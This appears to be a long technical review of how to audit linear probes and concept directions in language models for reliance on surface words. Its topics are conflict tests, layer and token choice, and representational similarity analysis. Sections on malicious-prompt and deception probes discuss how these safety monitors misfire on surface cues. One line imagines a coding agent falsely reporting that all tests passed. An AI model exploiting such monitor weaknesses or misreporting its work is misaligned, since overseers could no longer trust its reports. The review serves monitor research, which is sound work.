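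In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) give detailed instructions for writing texts of this kind. They trained linear probes to predict three things about a user's request before the model answers: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs a computation, and whether carrying it out would change anything in the world. One misleading query includes a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a live inventory check, but the answer is already in the query. Another query tests for the opposite error by asking for a tablet's battery percentage, which the model would have to look up, although the query contains no cue such as "current" or "live".

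The recipes also pair each misleading query with a control that has nearly the same wording but the opposite correct answer. For example, one query requires computing the value of a blank distance field from a courier's speed and travel time. In the control, the field already contains 51 kilometres, so no computation is necessary. An auditor should score both queries in each pair, because a probe that gives the same answer for both must be wrong about one.

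OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the queries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled each one without seeing the intended label, and checked that the query was natural and unambiguous and contained an identifiable misleading cue. Choo and colleagues finalized the resulting set of 220 queries before scoring any probe on it, and didn't use it for training or choosing layers. Without these precautions, bad labels could lower a probe's score and tuning to the test could raise it.

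The scores below are for probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The text baselines are classifiers that use word counts, word and character sequences, or sentence embeddings from a separate model.

| Does the request... | Probe, ordinary queries (%) | Probe, misleading queries (%) | Best text baseline, misleading queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| need outside information? | 97.3 | 72.7 | 64.9 |
| need a computation? | 97.3 | 67.1 | 55.7 |
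| change anything? | 99.2 | 97.3 | 79.5 |

Across all 220 misleading queries, the probes were right 79% of the time and the three baselines about 62%. The probes evidently use something that the baselines don't use. But the probes' accuracy on the first two questions is 25 to 30 points lower than on ordinary queries, so the misleading wording probably affects them too.

The test is also easier than it looks. A classifier misled by every cue would score close to zero, so a baseline score of 62% means most cues didn't mislead the baselines. Training may have given the cue words little weight, or other words in the query may have given away the right answer. The reviewing model judged whether a cue *could* mislead a reader, but nobody checked whether it misled a classifier that counts words. Selecting queries because they mislead a particular baseline would make that baseline look worse than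 it is, but an auditor can fairly check that the cue words have large weights in a classifier trained on the contrast texts.

The 97.3% for whether a request changes anything should be read more narrowly, because the labelling rules count only the explicit verb. "Find a hotel" is labelled as changing nothing, even if the user clearly means to book. A probe could score well by distinguishing actions the user requests from actions the query only quotes, as in a request to show the file path in a note that says to delete the file. That takes more than spotting the word "delete", but it doesn't require working out what the user wants.

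### Alarming words and familiar sentence frames

*False Sense of Security* applied conflict tests to probes for malicious prompts. The simplest test used the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process. These are word-only texts, and the probes flagged 40 to 80% of them as malicious.

In another test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content and kept the rest of each sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had scored 98.6 to 100% on the original data, but they classified only 8 to 37% of the rewritten prompts correctly and flagged most of them as malicious.

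The probes must have been responding to the wording that remained in the rewritten prompts, such as phrasings common in the malicious training prompts and rare in the harmless ones. A probe that responded only to the alarming word "bomb" would have passed, because the rewritten prompt doesn't contain it. When GPT-4o also reworded the sentences, the share classified correctly rose to between 83 and 100%. A conflict test therefore covers only the cue that its author separated from the concept, so a direction can pass a test for "bomb" and still rely on "How to make a".

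Two features of the design weaken the result. GPT-4o was instructed to use harmless words that look or sound like the harmful ones, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some rewritten prompts may therefore read like misspelt illegal requests, and it isn't obvious that a detector should let those through. The recovery after rewording was also not compared with results for *harmful* prompts reworded in the same way, so the probes might be treating anything in GPT-4o's style as harmless.

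The probes did much worse on unfamiliar data, mostly because they caught at most 43% of the harmful prompts. They also flagged safe prompts, and reliance on surface cues would produce both kinds of error.

When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, the same models answered with 96.5 to 100% accuracy. *False Sense of Security* concludes that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but the direct questions were about prompts from ordinary datasets, in which alarming words and harmful requests occur together. Asking the models about the rewritten prompts would have been a much better test.

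### Honest answers that resemble deception

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) calls for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour in AI. It tests two published deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B, one trained on honest and deceptive completions of facts and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. In every test, the model was openly following harmless instructions, so any alarm from the probes was false.

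| Task | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, reciting an actor's line | 87–100% for both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the fact probe |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a deceptive line, translating one into Spanish | below 36% for both probes |

The high rates show that the probes don't isolate an intention to deceive, but they don't establish that vocabulary is the reason. In the recital example, the model's whole answer is "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", which contains no word about lying. The instructions mention a "fabricated excuse", and attention could carry information about that phrase into the answer. But the probe might equally be responding to role-play, or to a student making excuses. In the sarcasm and wrong-answers tasks, the answers are also false, which is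 another possible explanation. An auditor could separate these explanations by removing "fabricated" from the instructions, then giving the actor a true line to recite.

The low rates are also hard to interpret. In the printed example of an alien's answer, the model names Russia as the largest country, which is true, so there was little for a deception probe to detect. In the printed paraphrase and translation, the model adds helpful commentary around the deceptive line. Gupta and colleagues average the probe's score over the whole answer, so the commentary may have lowered the average. The translated line is also in Spanish, so the low rate for translation could be due to the change of language rather than to the fact that translating a lie is honest.

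Because every answer is honest, the tests cover only one of the two conflict cells. A false-alarm rate also depends on the threshold. Suppose a probe flags anything above 5, and gives sarcastic remarks a score of 6 and real lies a score of 10. Its false-alarm rate on sarcasm is 100%, but a higher threshold would separate the lies from the sarcasm. Checking whether a probe can do this requires examples of real deception without the theatrical style, such as a coding agent's dry report that all tests passed when it had skipped one. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes in these settings.

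### Changing only a quantity

A test set can also keep the words almost constant while changing the meaning. Anthropic did this for its emotion vectors with the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", varying only the dose. It read the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model replies, so the measured token was the same in every prompt.

According to Anthropic's summary, the "afraid" vector activated more strongly and the "calm" vector less strongly as the Tylenol dose rose to life-threatening levels. The technology news site The Decoder gives the range as 500 to 16,000 mg. A vector that responded only to the words "tylenol" or "pain" would have given the same readout at every dose, so those words can't explain the change.

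When the "afraid" readout rises with the dose in a prompt, the number itself could explain at least part of the rise. "500" and "16,000" are tokenized differently, and the larger number may take up more tokens. The vector might also respond to any large number, or to numbers that often appear near words like "overdose" in the training data. To check, the auditor can put the same numbers into sentences where they pose no threat, such as steps walked in a day, and into sentences where a larger number is good news, such as dollars saved. If "afraid" rises with the dose, stays flat for the steps and falls with the savings, the size of the number isn't the explanation.

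Anthropic also tested 12 concept-only prompts, each suggesting an emotion without naming it. In one, the user is sitting with a cup of tea and watching the rain. The vectors generally responded to the matching prompts, though the "loving" vector responded to all 12, which Anthropic attributes to the model's tendency to reply with empathy. Some of the prompts still contain words closely associated with the emotion. The one for anger ends with "I want to scream", and the one for guilt contains "I feel terrible". The dose template controls vocabulary much more tightly, so it is better evidence that the vectors track more than words.

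Even a perfect result on the template would not show which meaning the vector represents. A vector for medical danger would rise with the dose just as a vector for fear would. Peiris raised this distinction about emotion vectors in general. Telling the two apart would require prompts in which someone is in danger but unafraid, or afraid of something harmless.

### Changing the language

Translation changes nearly all the word forms, but directions that Scherbakov and colleagues built from stories in four of their five languages worked almost perfectly on stories in the remaining one. These directions had more training stories than directions built from the test language alone. When the researchers used 150 stories per pole for both, directions from the other languages still did as well as those from the test language, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.000.

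The result doesn't rule out directions that track keywords. A Spanish apology contains "lo siento" where an English one contains "sorry", and a multilingual model may represent the two phrases similarly. A direction that tracks stock phrases of apology in any language could therefore pass the test. The words and the meaning still agree in the Spanish stories, so this isn't strictly a conflict test.

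An AUROC computed within each language compares Mandarin stories only with other Mandarin stories, so a high value in every language does not show that one threshold works for all of them. If Mandarin readouts were all lower than English ones, the AUROC would be unaffected, but a monitor with a threshold set on English texts could miss most cases in Mandarin.

Mandarin does differ from the rest. For each matched pair, Scherbakov and colleagues subtracted the activation of the story with the opposite concept from that of the story with the concept. This cancels anything the two stories share, including general features of the language. The resulting differences still separated Mandarin pairs from the others, with a median AUROC of 0.942 at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B and an AUROC above 0.9 for 850 of the 1,036 concepts. The AUROC was at least 0.97 at the embedding layer, so some of the separation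 starts as word identity, though later layers could also add differences in how Mandarin stories express the concept.

Scherbakov and colleagues report that this Mandarin offset is 9 to 12% as long as the main direction. That may understate how much the language matters. An offset of 12% would leave a cosine of at least 0.99 between the Mandarin direction and the others, but the median cosine for held-out languages was only about 0.95. One component shared by every concept also explains 18 to 25% of the offset's variation, so two unrelated concept directions could look slightly more alike in Mandarin because they share a language.

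A stricter test would combine the change of language with a conflict between words and meaning. For the apology direction, the auditor could use Spanish apologies that avoid the stock phrases, along with Spanish grammar notes that quote "lo siento". The auditor could also use words that look the same in two languages but differ in meaning. "Gift" is German for poison, so a direction for danger should respond to a bottle labelled "Gift" in a German story but not to a parcel labelled "Gift" in an English one.

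## Choosing the layer and the token position

The same contrast texts give a different direction at every layer and token position, so an auditor of a 36-layer model has dozens of readouts to choose from. Some may do much better on a conflict test than others, but researchers usually choose on other grounds. They often assume that early layers represent words and later layers represent meaning.

### How researchers choose a layer

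A common method is to score every layer on validation data and keep the best. *TRACE* (2026), a method for detecting and reducing harmful output while a model is writing, trains a linear probe at each candidate layer to separate harmful from safe responses. It keeps the layer with the highest average accuracy over five splits of one dataset, and uses a second dataset only to check that layer. Reporting the best layer's score on the data used to select it inflates the score, but often only slightly. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes twelve layers per model, the average inflation in accuracy was between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task.

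For an audit, the bigger problem is that almost any layer can score well when the words alone reveal the label. Scherbakov and colleagues tested how much of a story the readout needs to classify it. Only blocks 18 to 27 of Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.95 with the first 64 tokens, but every block from 1 to 36 did with the first 128. A readout at block 1 is close to a word count, so a high validation score on texts of this length hardly narrows the choice of layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) makes a related objection, that the layer where a probe does best may be the one where the contrast texts differ most in surface form.

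*Geometric Evolution Maps* instead follows the direction from layer to layer and picks the depth at which it settles. This avoids choosing a direction that is still changing, but a direction can also settle on a confound. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* similarly looks for a stable direction, picking the layer at which directions from separate halves of the topics agree best. It uses ten topics for selection and fifteen others for evaluation. For Yoruba texts in the AfroLlama model, with activations averaged over tokens, this rule alone would have picked layer 2, where the agreement was 0.943. But the sentiment direction at that layer had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. The paper therefore accepts a layer only if this absolute cosine is below 0.15, and in this case no layer qualified. Moving the threshold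 between 0.10 and 0.25 changed which layer was chosen, or whether any was, in eight of 24 combinations of model, language and pooling.

A high score at some layer may also just reflect information that the residual stream has carried from many layers earlier. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore picks the layer where the average probe score on positive examples rises most steeply, on the grounds that the model is building the concept there rather than retaining it. This is reasonable for tracing how a model computes something, but it doesn't rule out a word confound, because attention heads that copy words associated with the concept into a position would also produce a steep rise.

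Other researchers fix the depth in advance, often at about two thirds of the way through the model. Scherbakov and colleagues used layer 24 of 36 to compare prompt formats, and layer 18, chosen in advance, to study reasoning. Fixing the depth requires no labelled data and prevents researchers from picking the layer that gives the most interesting result, but the depth may be wrong for a particular model or concept. As a compromise, Scherbakov and colleagues searched only the middle third of the layers for steering, which keeps the search short and excludes the layers closest to the input and output words.

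### The layer that steers best

The last common method is to steer with the direction at each layer and keep the layer where steering works best. Its advantage is that it tests whether the direction affects what the model does. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) uses this method for a direction that makes models write analogies, scoring every layer of 14 models on 100 development prompts.

The best layer varies a great deal between models. In Qwen-2.5-32B, it was layer 45 for the base model and layer 25 for the instruction-tuned version. In the base version of Gemma-2-27B, it was layer 0. The three Gemma base models had much lower best scores (1.36 to 1.88) than their instruction-tuned versions (3.52 to 3.90), so their best layers may be little better than the others. In all 14 models, the best layer came before the depth at which the direction stabilises, by 3 to 25 layers, and by more than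 five layers in 11 of them. *From Geometry to Behavior* reports these results but describes the best layers as consistently close to that depth, which the results don't support.

The best layer for steering also may not be the best one for reading. Scherbakov and colleagues found that steering expressed the concept most strongly at layers 19, 14 and 22 in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b, while the readout was clearest at layers 23, 15 and 24. The effect of an added vector depends on what all the later blocks do to it, whereas a readout depends only on what the earlier blocks have written. Without steering, they could predict the best steering layers to within one layer from the attention and MLP writes recorded on the stories. Their formula multiplies together the factors by which each later block shrinks or amplifies the added vector.

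### Paraphrases against sentences with the same words

Rizwan and colleagues used sets of three sentences to test the belief that deeper layers represent meaning rather than wording. One set starts with "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building". Its paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle". Its distractor replaces "inside" with "outside", which changes the meaning but keeps nearly every word of the original. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the three distances were randomly ordered, a layer would pass a third of the time.

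They ran the test on about 5,000 sets of image captions like these and on 125,000 sets of factual prompts, where the distractor replaces one person or place with another. The models were pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, plus two embedding models, which are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. With activations averaged over tokens, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and they still produced many errors on the captions. The embedding models were almost perfect on the factual prompts but did badly on captions in which only an attribute or a relation changed.

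Two other measurements also dipped at mid-depth. The linear probes that recover the input token were least accurate there, and so were the layers' scores on several tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings. Rizwan and colleagues place this trough at 40 to 60% of the way through the network. Word identity becomes harder to recover in these layers, but performance on tasks that require meaning doesn't improve to compensate. It recovers later and usually peaks in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. (Two kinds of task had no trough. Reranking scores stayed nearly constant, and clustering improved unevenly with depth.)

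This is good evidence against a steady progression from words to meaning. It is weaker evidence that word forms cause the errors, because the distractors also share most of their meaning with the originals. Both motorcycle captions are about a parked motorcycle and a building, so a layer that represented only the topic could not distinguish them. The errors were also most common where the input token was hardest to recover, the opposite of what we would expect if token identity caused them directly. Shared phrasing could still cause the errors even if individual tokens are hard to decode.

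### Why the middle can still be the best place to read a concept

Scherbakov and colleagues found that concept directions work best in roughly the region where Rizwan and colleagues found the trough. They measured the readout's signal-to-noise ratio on individual tokens, which is roughly the distance between a concept's two poles compared with the scatter within each. The best layers were 64% of the way through Qwen3-8B, 47% through Llama-3.1-8B and 57% through gemma-2-9b.

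The MLPs' effect on the concept also changes near the middle of the network. Scherbakov and colleagues measured each block's write along the concept's final direction, the one at the end of the network. In all three models, the MLP writes were negative for a stretch of blocks, partly cancelling what attention had added along the direction. They then turned positive and reinforced it, starting at 53%, 47% and 55% of depth respectively. The exact crossing point depends on the direction used: in Qwen3-8B it was block 19 for the final direction and block 22 for the direction at the current block.

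One possible explanation is that the middle MLPs remove word identity and leave the meaning. Scherbakov and colleagues added a small push along a direction to an MLP's input and measured how far its output moved along the same direction. At block 10, the MLP cancelled 19% of a push along a typical concept direction and about 33% of a push along a direction for a telltale word. They cite this difference as evidence that their directions capture more than vocabulary.

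However, the MLP also cancelled 34% of a push along a random direction, so its cancellation isn't specific to words. The best predictor of how much it cancelled was how much the activations vary along a direction. MLPs shrink directions with little variation more strongly, and both word directions and random directions have little variation. The result still favours the middle layers, because several blocks in a row shrink the word directions more than the concept directions. But attention keeps adding word information to the residual stream, so a direction at block 22 can contain plenty of it.

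In Qwen3-8B, the correlation between the readout and the current word falls from 0.36 to 0.075 with depth, but the correlation with preceding words levels off around block 12 and is still high at block 22. A deep readout at one token is therefore less closely tied to that token but may still reflect the words around it. Very late layers have the further drawback that the readout increasingly reflects words the model may be about to write.

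### One network, several verdicts

These results can all be true of the same network, because they measure different quantities. Suppose word identity and meaning have the following strengths in an invented network:

| Depth | Word | Meaning | Word ÷ meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Late | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

A probe for the input token depends on the strength of the word component, so its accuracy is lowest in the middle layers and partly recovers in later ones. Scores on a benchmark that requires meaning are also lowest in the middle layers. A measure of the word component's strength relative to meaning falls steadily from the first layer to the last. Ait Hou and Hwa used a ratio of this last kind, which is consistent with the fall they found with depth in GPT-2. The ratio stayed above zero at every layer of all the models they tested, so a shared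 word had more effect than a shared meaning throughout.

None of these columns predicts where a given concept direction will work best. Subtracting the two averages removes any word content that is equally common in both sets of contrast texts. The direction also only needs to capture one distinction, such as admitting or hiding an error, whereas the embedding benchmark tests many aspects of a text's meaning. The middle layers could represent that distinction clearly and still do poorly on the benchmark.

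A curve that falls with depth can also mislead if it mixes information from the word and from its context. Conditional probing separates the two. Hewitt and colleagues used it on RoBERTa, a 12-layer model from 2019, and found that part-of-speech information seems to fade in the later layers because only the part already available from the word itself fades. In ELMo, the gap between the first and second contextual layers shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits for coarse part-of-speech tags under conditional probing.

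The correction's effect depends on the property, though. It reduced the differences between RoBERTa's layers for grammatical relations but made no difference for named entities or sentiment. Concepts such as deception are probably more like sentiment than like parts of speech, so an auditor shouldn't assume that conditioning on the words will change which layer is best. The correction is still worth running at each layer, because it shows where the readout adds the most information beyond a word count.

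### What early readability can and can't prove

An auditor might dismiss a concept readout that works in the first layer as a word detector. Fabien, of the AI auditing organisation SaferAI, used a similar rule in experiments on the older model GPT-J. The experiments replaced the part of an activation along a direction with the corresponding part from another sentence's activation. Fabien reasoned that if this works for a complex concept in the first or last layer, it is probably just swapping one token for another. In support, a gender direction that Fabien found in the middle of the network using English sentences also worked on French ones. Fabien later became less enthusiastic about the method, partly because removing the gender direction didn't consistently reduce bias on benchmarks.

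Results from images show why the rule is too simple for the first layer. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both text and images. They took the activation at a word such as "Jupiter", subtracted the average activation over 100 other words, and used the result as the concept direction. They then adjusted the pixels of a plain grey picture until its activations at the same layer pointed along that direction. To test the result, they gave GPT-5 the picture and the concept's category and asked it to guess what the picture showed.

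At layer 1 of 34, GPT-5, given the category as a hint, recognised more than half of the pictures of animals, half of the activities, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations. The seasons result is less impressive because there are only four to guess from. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only the animals. The method can miss real alignment if the search for a picture fails, so Wybitul and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

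A picture of a dog contains no tokens, so a match at layer 1 shows that the direction for "dog" has some connection with what dogs look like, beyond the letters or the token number. A readout that works at an early layer therefore doesn't necessarily respond to word identity alone. But the match could also arise because the model places pictures of dogs close to its vector for the word "dog", which would make the picture resemble a word. And even if the vector reflects what dogs look like, it may not depend on context. At layer 1, the vector for "seal" has had little chance to change based on whether the sentence is about an animal or an envelope. The layer number alone doesn't show whether the vector depends on context, but a conflict test that uses the word in both senses would.

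### Which token to read

The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer, and the two interact. In early layers, attention has moved little information between tokens, so most of what the model represents about "Jupiter" is still at the tokens of that word. Wybitul and colleagues therefore read the word itself. They adapted their method from work by Lindsey, which instead places the word in the request "Tell me about" and reads the last token of the prompt. The word's own position is also the riskiest place to look for meaning that doesn't depend on the word, because the word's embedding contributes most directly there.

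The last token's representation can summarise everything before it, but it also depends on which token comes last. Rizwan and colleagues found that averages over all tokens usually separated paraphrases from distractors better than the last token did. This advantage was clear on the factual prompts and less clear on the captions. When they changed the instruction in front of the text, the curve across layers stayed almost the same for averages (a distance correlation of 0.993) but changed more for the last token (0.78).

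*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) also got better results from averaging over tokens than from using the last token, which it suggests is too sensitive to position and final punctuation. However, its aim was to represent which language a text is in. Almost every word is evidence of that, so averaging suits that aim well. The result doesn't support averaging for an auditor who wants to exclude vocabulary.

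*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* found the opposite for repeatability. Sentiment directions from the final token agreed better across topics than directions from averaged activations in every English and Hausa comparison, though results for Yoruba were mixed. The choice of pooling also doesn't fix a badly chosen framing. The average cosine between Noël's directions from different framings was about as low with the last token (0.35) as with averaged activations.

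Other ways of combining tokens give some of them more weight. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares three methods for detecting environmental, social and governance topics. The last token worked best for the environmental task. Max pooling, which takes the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens, worked best for the social and governance tasks. The paper suggests that max pooling helps when only a few tokens have a strong signal. The same sensitivity is a risk for an auditor, because a single use of the word "lie" in a comment about timestamps could determine the result for a whole transcript.

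*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes attention pooling, in which training determines how much weight each token gets. If telltale words predict the label in the training texts, the probe can learn to put most of its weight on them. An auditor can easily check for this by inspecting the weights. Simple averaging learns no weights. With a dot product, averaging the activations and then scoring the result gives the same score as scoring each token and then averaging, so the auditor can see which tokens contributed most. The two can differ with the cosine, which divides each token's score by the length of its activation.

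### Why a shared template token doesn't remove the words

Many researchers read a token from the chat template, the fixed markers that a model's developers place around each message. The token's embedding cancels because it is the same in every text, but the blocks' writes bring the words back, starting with the first attention block. For one attention head, let $a_w$ be the average share of attention that goes from the template token to word $w$ in the concept texts, and $b_w$ the share in the other texts. The head's contribution to the direction is

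$$\Delta = W \sum_w (a_w - b_w)\, \hat{e}_w$$

Here $\hat{e}_w$ is the word's embedding after the model's usual rescaling, and $W$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. The sum counts words as the embedding-layer direction $v_0$ does, but it weights them by their share of attention instead of their frequency and multiplies the result by $W$. Attention weighting can increase a word's influence. If "sorry" makes up 1% of the tokens in apologies but receives 10% of the attention, it counts ten times as much as it would in a simple average. Later blocks can also use context, but they include the heads that copy exact tokens and whole words.

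Two template tokens can also give very different results, even though neither carries content. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares them on a benchmark of 512 concepts in five classes. For moods, steering succeeded about 73% of the time with directions taken at the marker that opens a speaker's header, and 99% of the time with directions taken at the marker that closes it. The paper therefore uses attention to pick the token at each block that seems to hold the most information about the concept. These results are for steering, so they don't show which marker gives the better readout, but they do show that reproducing a direction requires knowing exactly which template token it came from.

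Ordinary punctuation has some of the same advantages. At block 22 of Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.16 for punctuation, 1.90 for function words such as "the", and 1.64 for content words. The order was the same from block 7 onwards but reversed at the embedding layer. A full stop has the same embedding in an apology and in a spelling guide, so most of the difference between its activations in the two texts at later layers must come from the context.

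This makes punctuation a good place to read a concept, and averaging the readout over punctuation marks is a low-compute alternative to averaging over every token. It reduces the influence of the current word, but information about earlier words can still reach a full stop through attention, just as it can reach a template token. The texts also need similar punctuation, because a set with more exclamation marks would add another difference to the average.

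### The peak layer is often poorly determined

Even with the token fixed, the highest-scoring layer may not be a reliable choice. Noël resampled the items behind published evaluation-awareness scores and checked whether the best layer changed. In the median case it moved across 26% of the network, or about seven layers in a 28-layer model, and in the worst case across 83%. Depending on the case, between 1 and 11 different layers scored highest at least once. The curve of scores across layers is nearly flat at the top, so a small change in the items is enough to move the peak.

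Manek's original study reported that the best layer's relative depth changes with model size. Noël concludes that this may be true but that a single best layer can't show it, and recommends reporting how often each layer comes out best. A flat curve also explains how choosing the peak can inflate accuracy by less than 0.02 even when the choice of layer is unstable. If ten layers score almost the same, the auditor's choice among them barely affects the score, but it may greatly affect how much the readout depends on words, which the ordinary score doesn't measure.

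Noël originally recommended leaving out the first and last layers, but withdrew the advice after testing it on framings that had not been used to develop it. The estimated effect on how reliably the scores distinguish between models ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, so the rule might have helped or done harm. The test concerned comparisons between models, not word confounds, but it is a reason to check such rules before relying on them.

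### Choosing on conflict texts

The best criterion for an audit is the one the auditor ultimately cares about, which is whether the readout follows the meaning when the words point the other way. The choice can go as follows:

1. Write the conflict texts and divide them into a selection set and a final test set. Keep texts on the same topic, and texts that are near copies of each other, in the same set.
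2. Build the direction at every layer for a few token positions decided in advance, such as the closing template marker, the punctuation marks and the average over all tokens.
3. On the selection set, compute two AUROCs for each combination: one for ordinary texts with and without the concept, and one for concept-only texts against word-only texts.
4. Drop any combination that does poorly on ordinary texts or whose direction is close to one for an obvious confound, such as length.
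5. Choose from the middle of a range of layers that do well on the conflict texts, and score that choice once on the final test set.

Here are invented results for the apology direction at one token position:

| Layer | AUROC, ordinary texts | AUROC, concept-only against word-only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 18 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 22 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

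The usual method would pick layer 12, where a spelling guide that quotes "sorry" gets a higher readout than a real apology without the word more often than not. Layers 18 and 22 do much better on these conflict texts, and almost as well as layer 12 on ordinary texts. With 50 texts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gap between these two layers is too small to act on. A layer between them, such as 20, is a sensible choice if its own scores are similar. If no layer scored above 0.5 on the conflict texts, the direction would be unfit for this purpose, and the auditor should rewrite the contrast texts.

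Once the auditor uses conflict texts to choose the layer, the scores on those texts are no longer an independent test, so the final set has to stay unused until the end. Any control directions must go through the same search, because the best of many layers tends to score higher by chance than one layer fixed in advance. The auditor should publish both curves for every layer and position, and how often each layer scores best when the texts are resampled. Readers can then see whether the result holds over a broad range of layers or depends on a single one.

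## Removing word overlap from comparisons of representational similarity

A conflict test examines one direction at a time. An auditor who has directions for dozens of concepts may also want to know whether they are sensibly arranged relative to one another, for instance whether "afraid" lies closer to "nervous" than to "calm". The usual method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience. Word identity can also distort RSA, because texts about related concepts tend to share words. If the stories about fear and the stories about nervousness both mention trembling hands, the two concepts will appear similar even in a comparison based only on word counts.

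### Three tables of distances

RSA compares tables of distances between the same items, which can be words, texts or concepts. For a set of concepts, the auditor makes three tables:

- The layer table has the distance between each two concepts' average activations at one layer, usually one minus their cosine.
- The meaning table has distances from human ratings, or from labels (0 if two concepts belong to the same category, 1 if they don't).
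- The word table shows how little vocabulary the texts for two concepts share, for example one minus the cosine between their TF-IDF word counts.

The auditor then ranks the pairs in each table from closest to furthest and correlates the ranks. Ranking makes it possible to compare tables that have different units. Here are invented ranks for four concepts, where the stories about lying and honesty share words such as "truth", and the stories about bluffing take place at card tables:

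| Pair | Meaning | Words | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| lying, bluffing | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| honesty, frankness | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| bluffing, frankness | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| bluffing, honesty | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| lying, frankness | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| lying, honesty | 6 | 1 | 2 |

For $m$ pairs without ties, and with $d$ for the difference between a pair's two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

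The squared differences between the layer and meaning columns add up to 32, so $\rho$ is 0.09. Those between the layer and word columns add up to 4, so $\rho$ is 0.89. The layer therefore seems to group the concepts by vocabulary.

RSA compares the relations between items rather than the features of each space (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024, *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*), so it needs no trained mapping between activations and ratings. Its advantage over a single direction, according to Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, is that the full table of distances between items captures what any linear projection could extract, provided the noise is equal in all directions, whereas a linear decoder shows one projection of the arrangement.

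Emotions are a popular test case. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* notes that Anthropic's 171 emotion vectors vary mainly in valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated), as human ratings do. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared maps of emotions with human ratings layer by layer. The match was better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B. The test for chance shuffled the emotion labels, so it can't rule out shared vocabulary as the reason for the match.

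Using images instead of text avoids word overlap. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) also built emotion vectors from images, and found that the vectors generally agreed better with human ratings of valence than of arousal. But it used only six emotions, so any correlation is fragile.

### Partial correlation

Vocabulary and meaning usually go together, so a layer that follows only vocabulary will still correlate with the meaning table. Partial correlation estimates how much of the match remains once the word table is held constant. Write $r_{LM}$ for the correlation between layer and meaning, $r_{LW}$ for layer and words, and $r_{MW}$ for meaning and words. Then

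$$r_{LM \cdot W} = \frac{r_{LM} - r_{LW}\, r_{MW}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{LW}^2)(1 - r_{MW}^2)}}$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.50 between layer and meaning, 0.70 between layer and words, and 0.50 between words and meaning. From the words alone, we would expect a layer-meaning correlation of 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, which leaves 0.15 in the numerator. The denominator is the square root of 0.51 × 0.75, or 0.62, so the corrected correlation is 0.24. Holding meaning constant instead gives a correlation of 0.60 between layer and words. This layer is arranged partly by meaning, but much more by vocabulary.

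The correction can also raise a correlation. In the example of lying and bluffing, words and meaning have a correlation of −0.37 because opposites share vocabulary, and the formula turns the 0.09 into 0.96. The layer's ranks are close to a compromise between the other two columns, so the raw figure concealed the part that follows meaning. (With six pairs, such a value could easily be luck.)

### Several confounds at once

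Word overlap takes several forms, so an auditor may have separate confound tables for shared words, shared character sequences and differences in length. The auditor then regresses the ranks in the layer table on all of these tables, does the same for the meaning table, and correlates the residuals. With a single confound table, this gives the same number as the formula.

Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, controlled for word frequency, length and spelling. They asked 40 people to pick the odd one out in triplets of German nouns and to rate how concrete each noun was. For fastText, a set of static word vectors, the correlation with the concreteness table was 0.30 with or without these controls. The other four models' correlations changed by at most 0.01.

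The correction removed little because Iaia and colleagues had already matched many of the 40 nouns on these properties. Their result is good evidence that concreteness affects the word vectors. But all the vectors were either static or input embeddings, so the result doesn't show how a model represents a word in context.

Variance partitioning uses the same regressions to divide up what the tables explain. Write $R^2$ for the share of variance in the layer table that a regression explains. *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* gives the formulas for two predictors, which here become

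$$\text{unique to meaning} = R^2_{M+W} - R^2_W$$
$$\text{unique to words} = R^2_{M+W} - R^2_M$$
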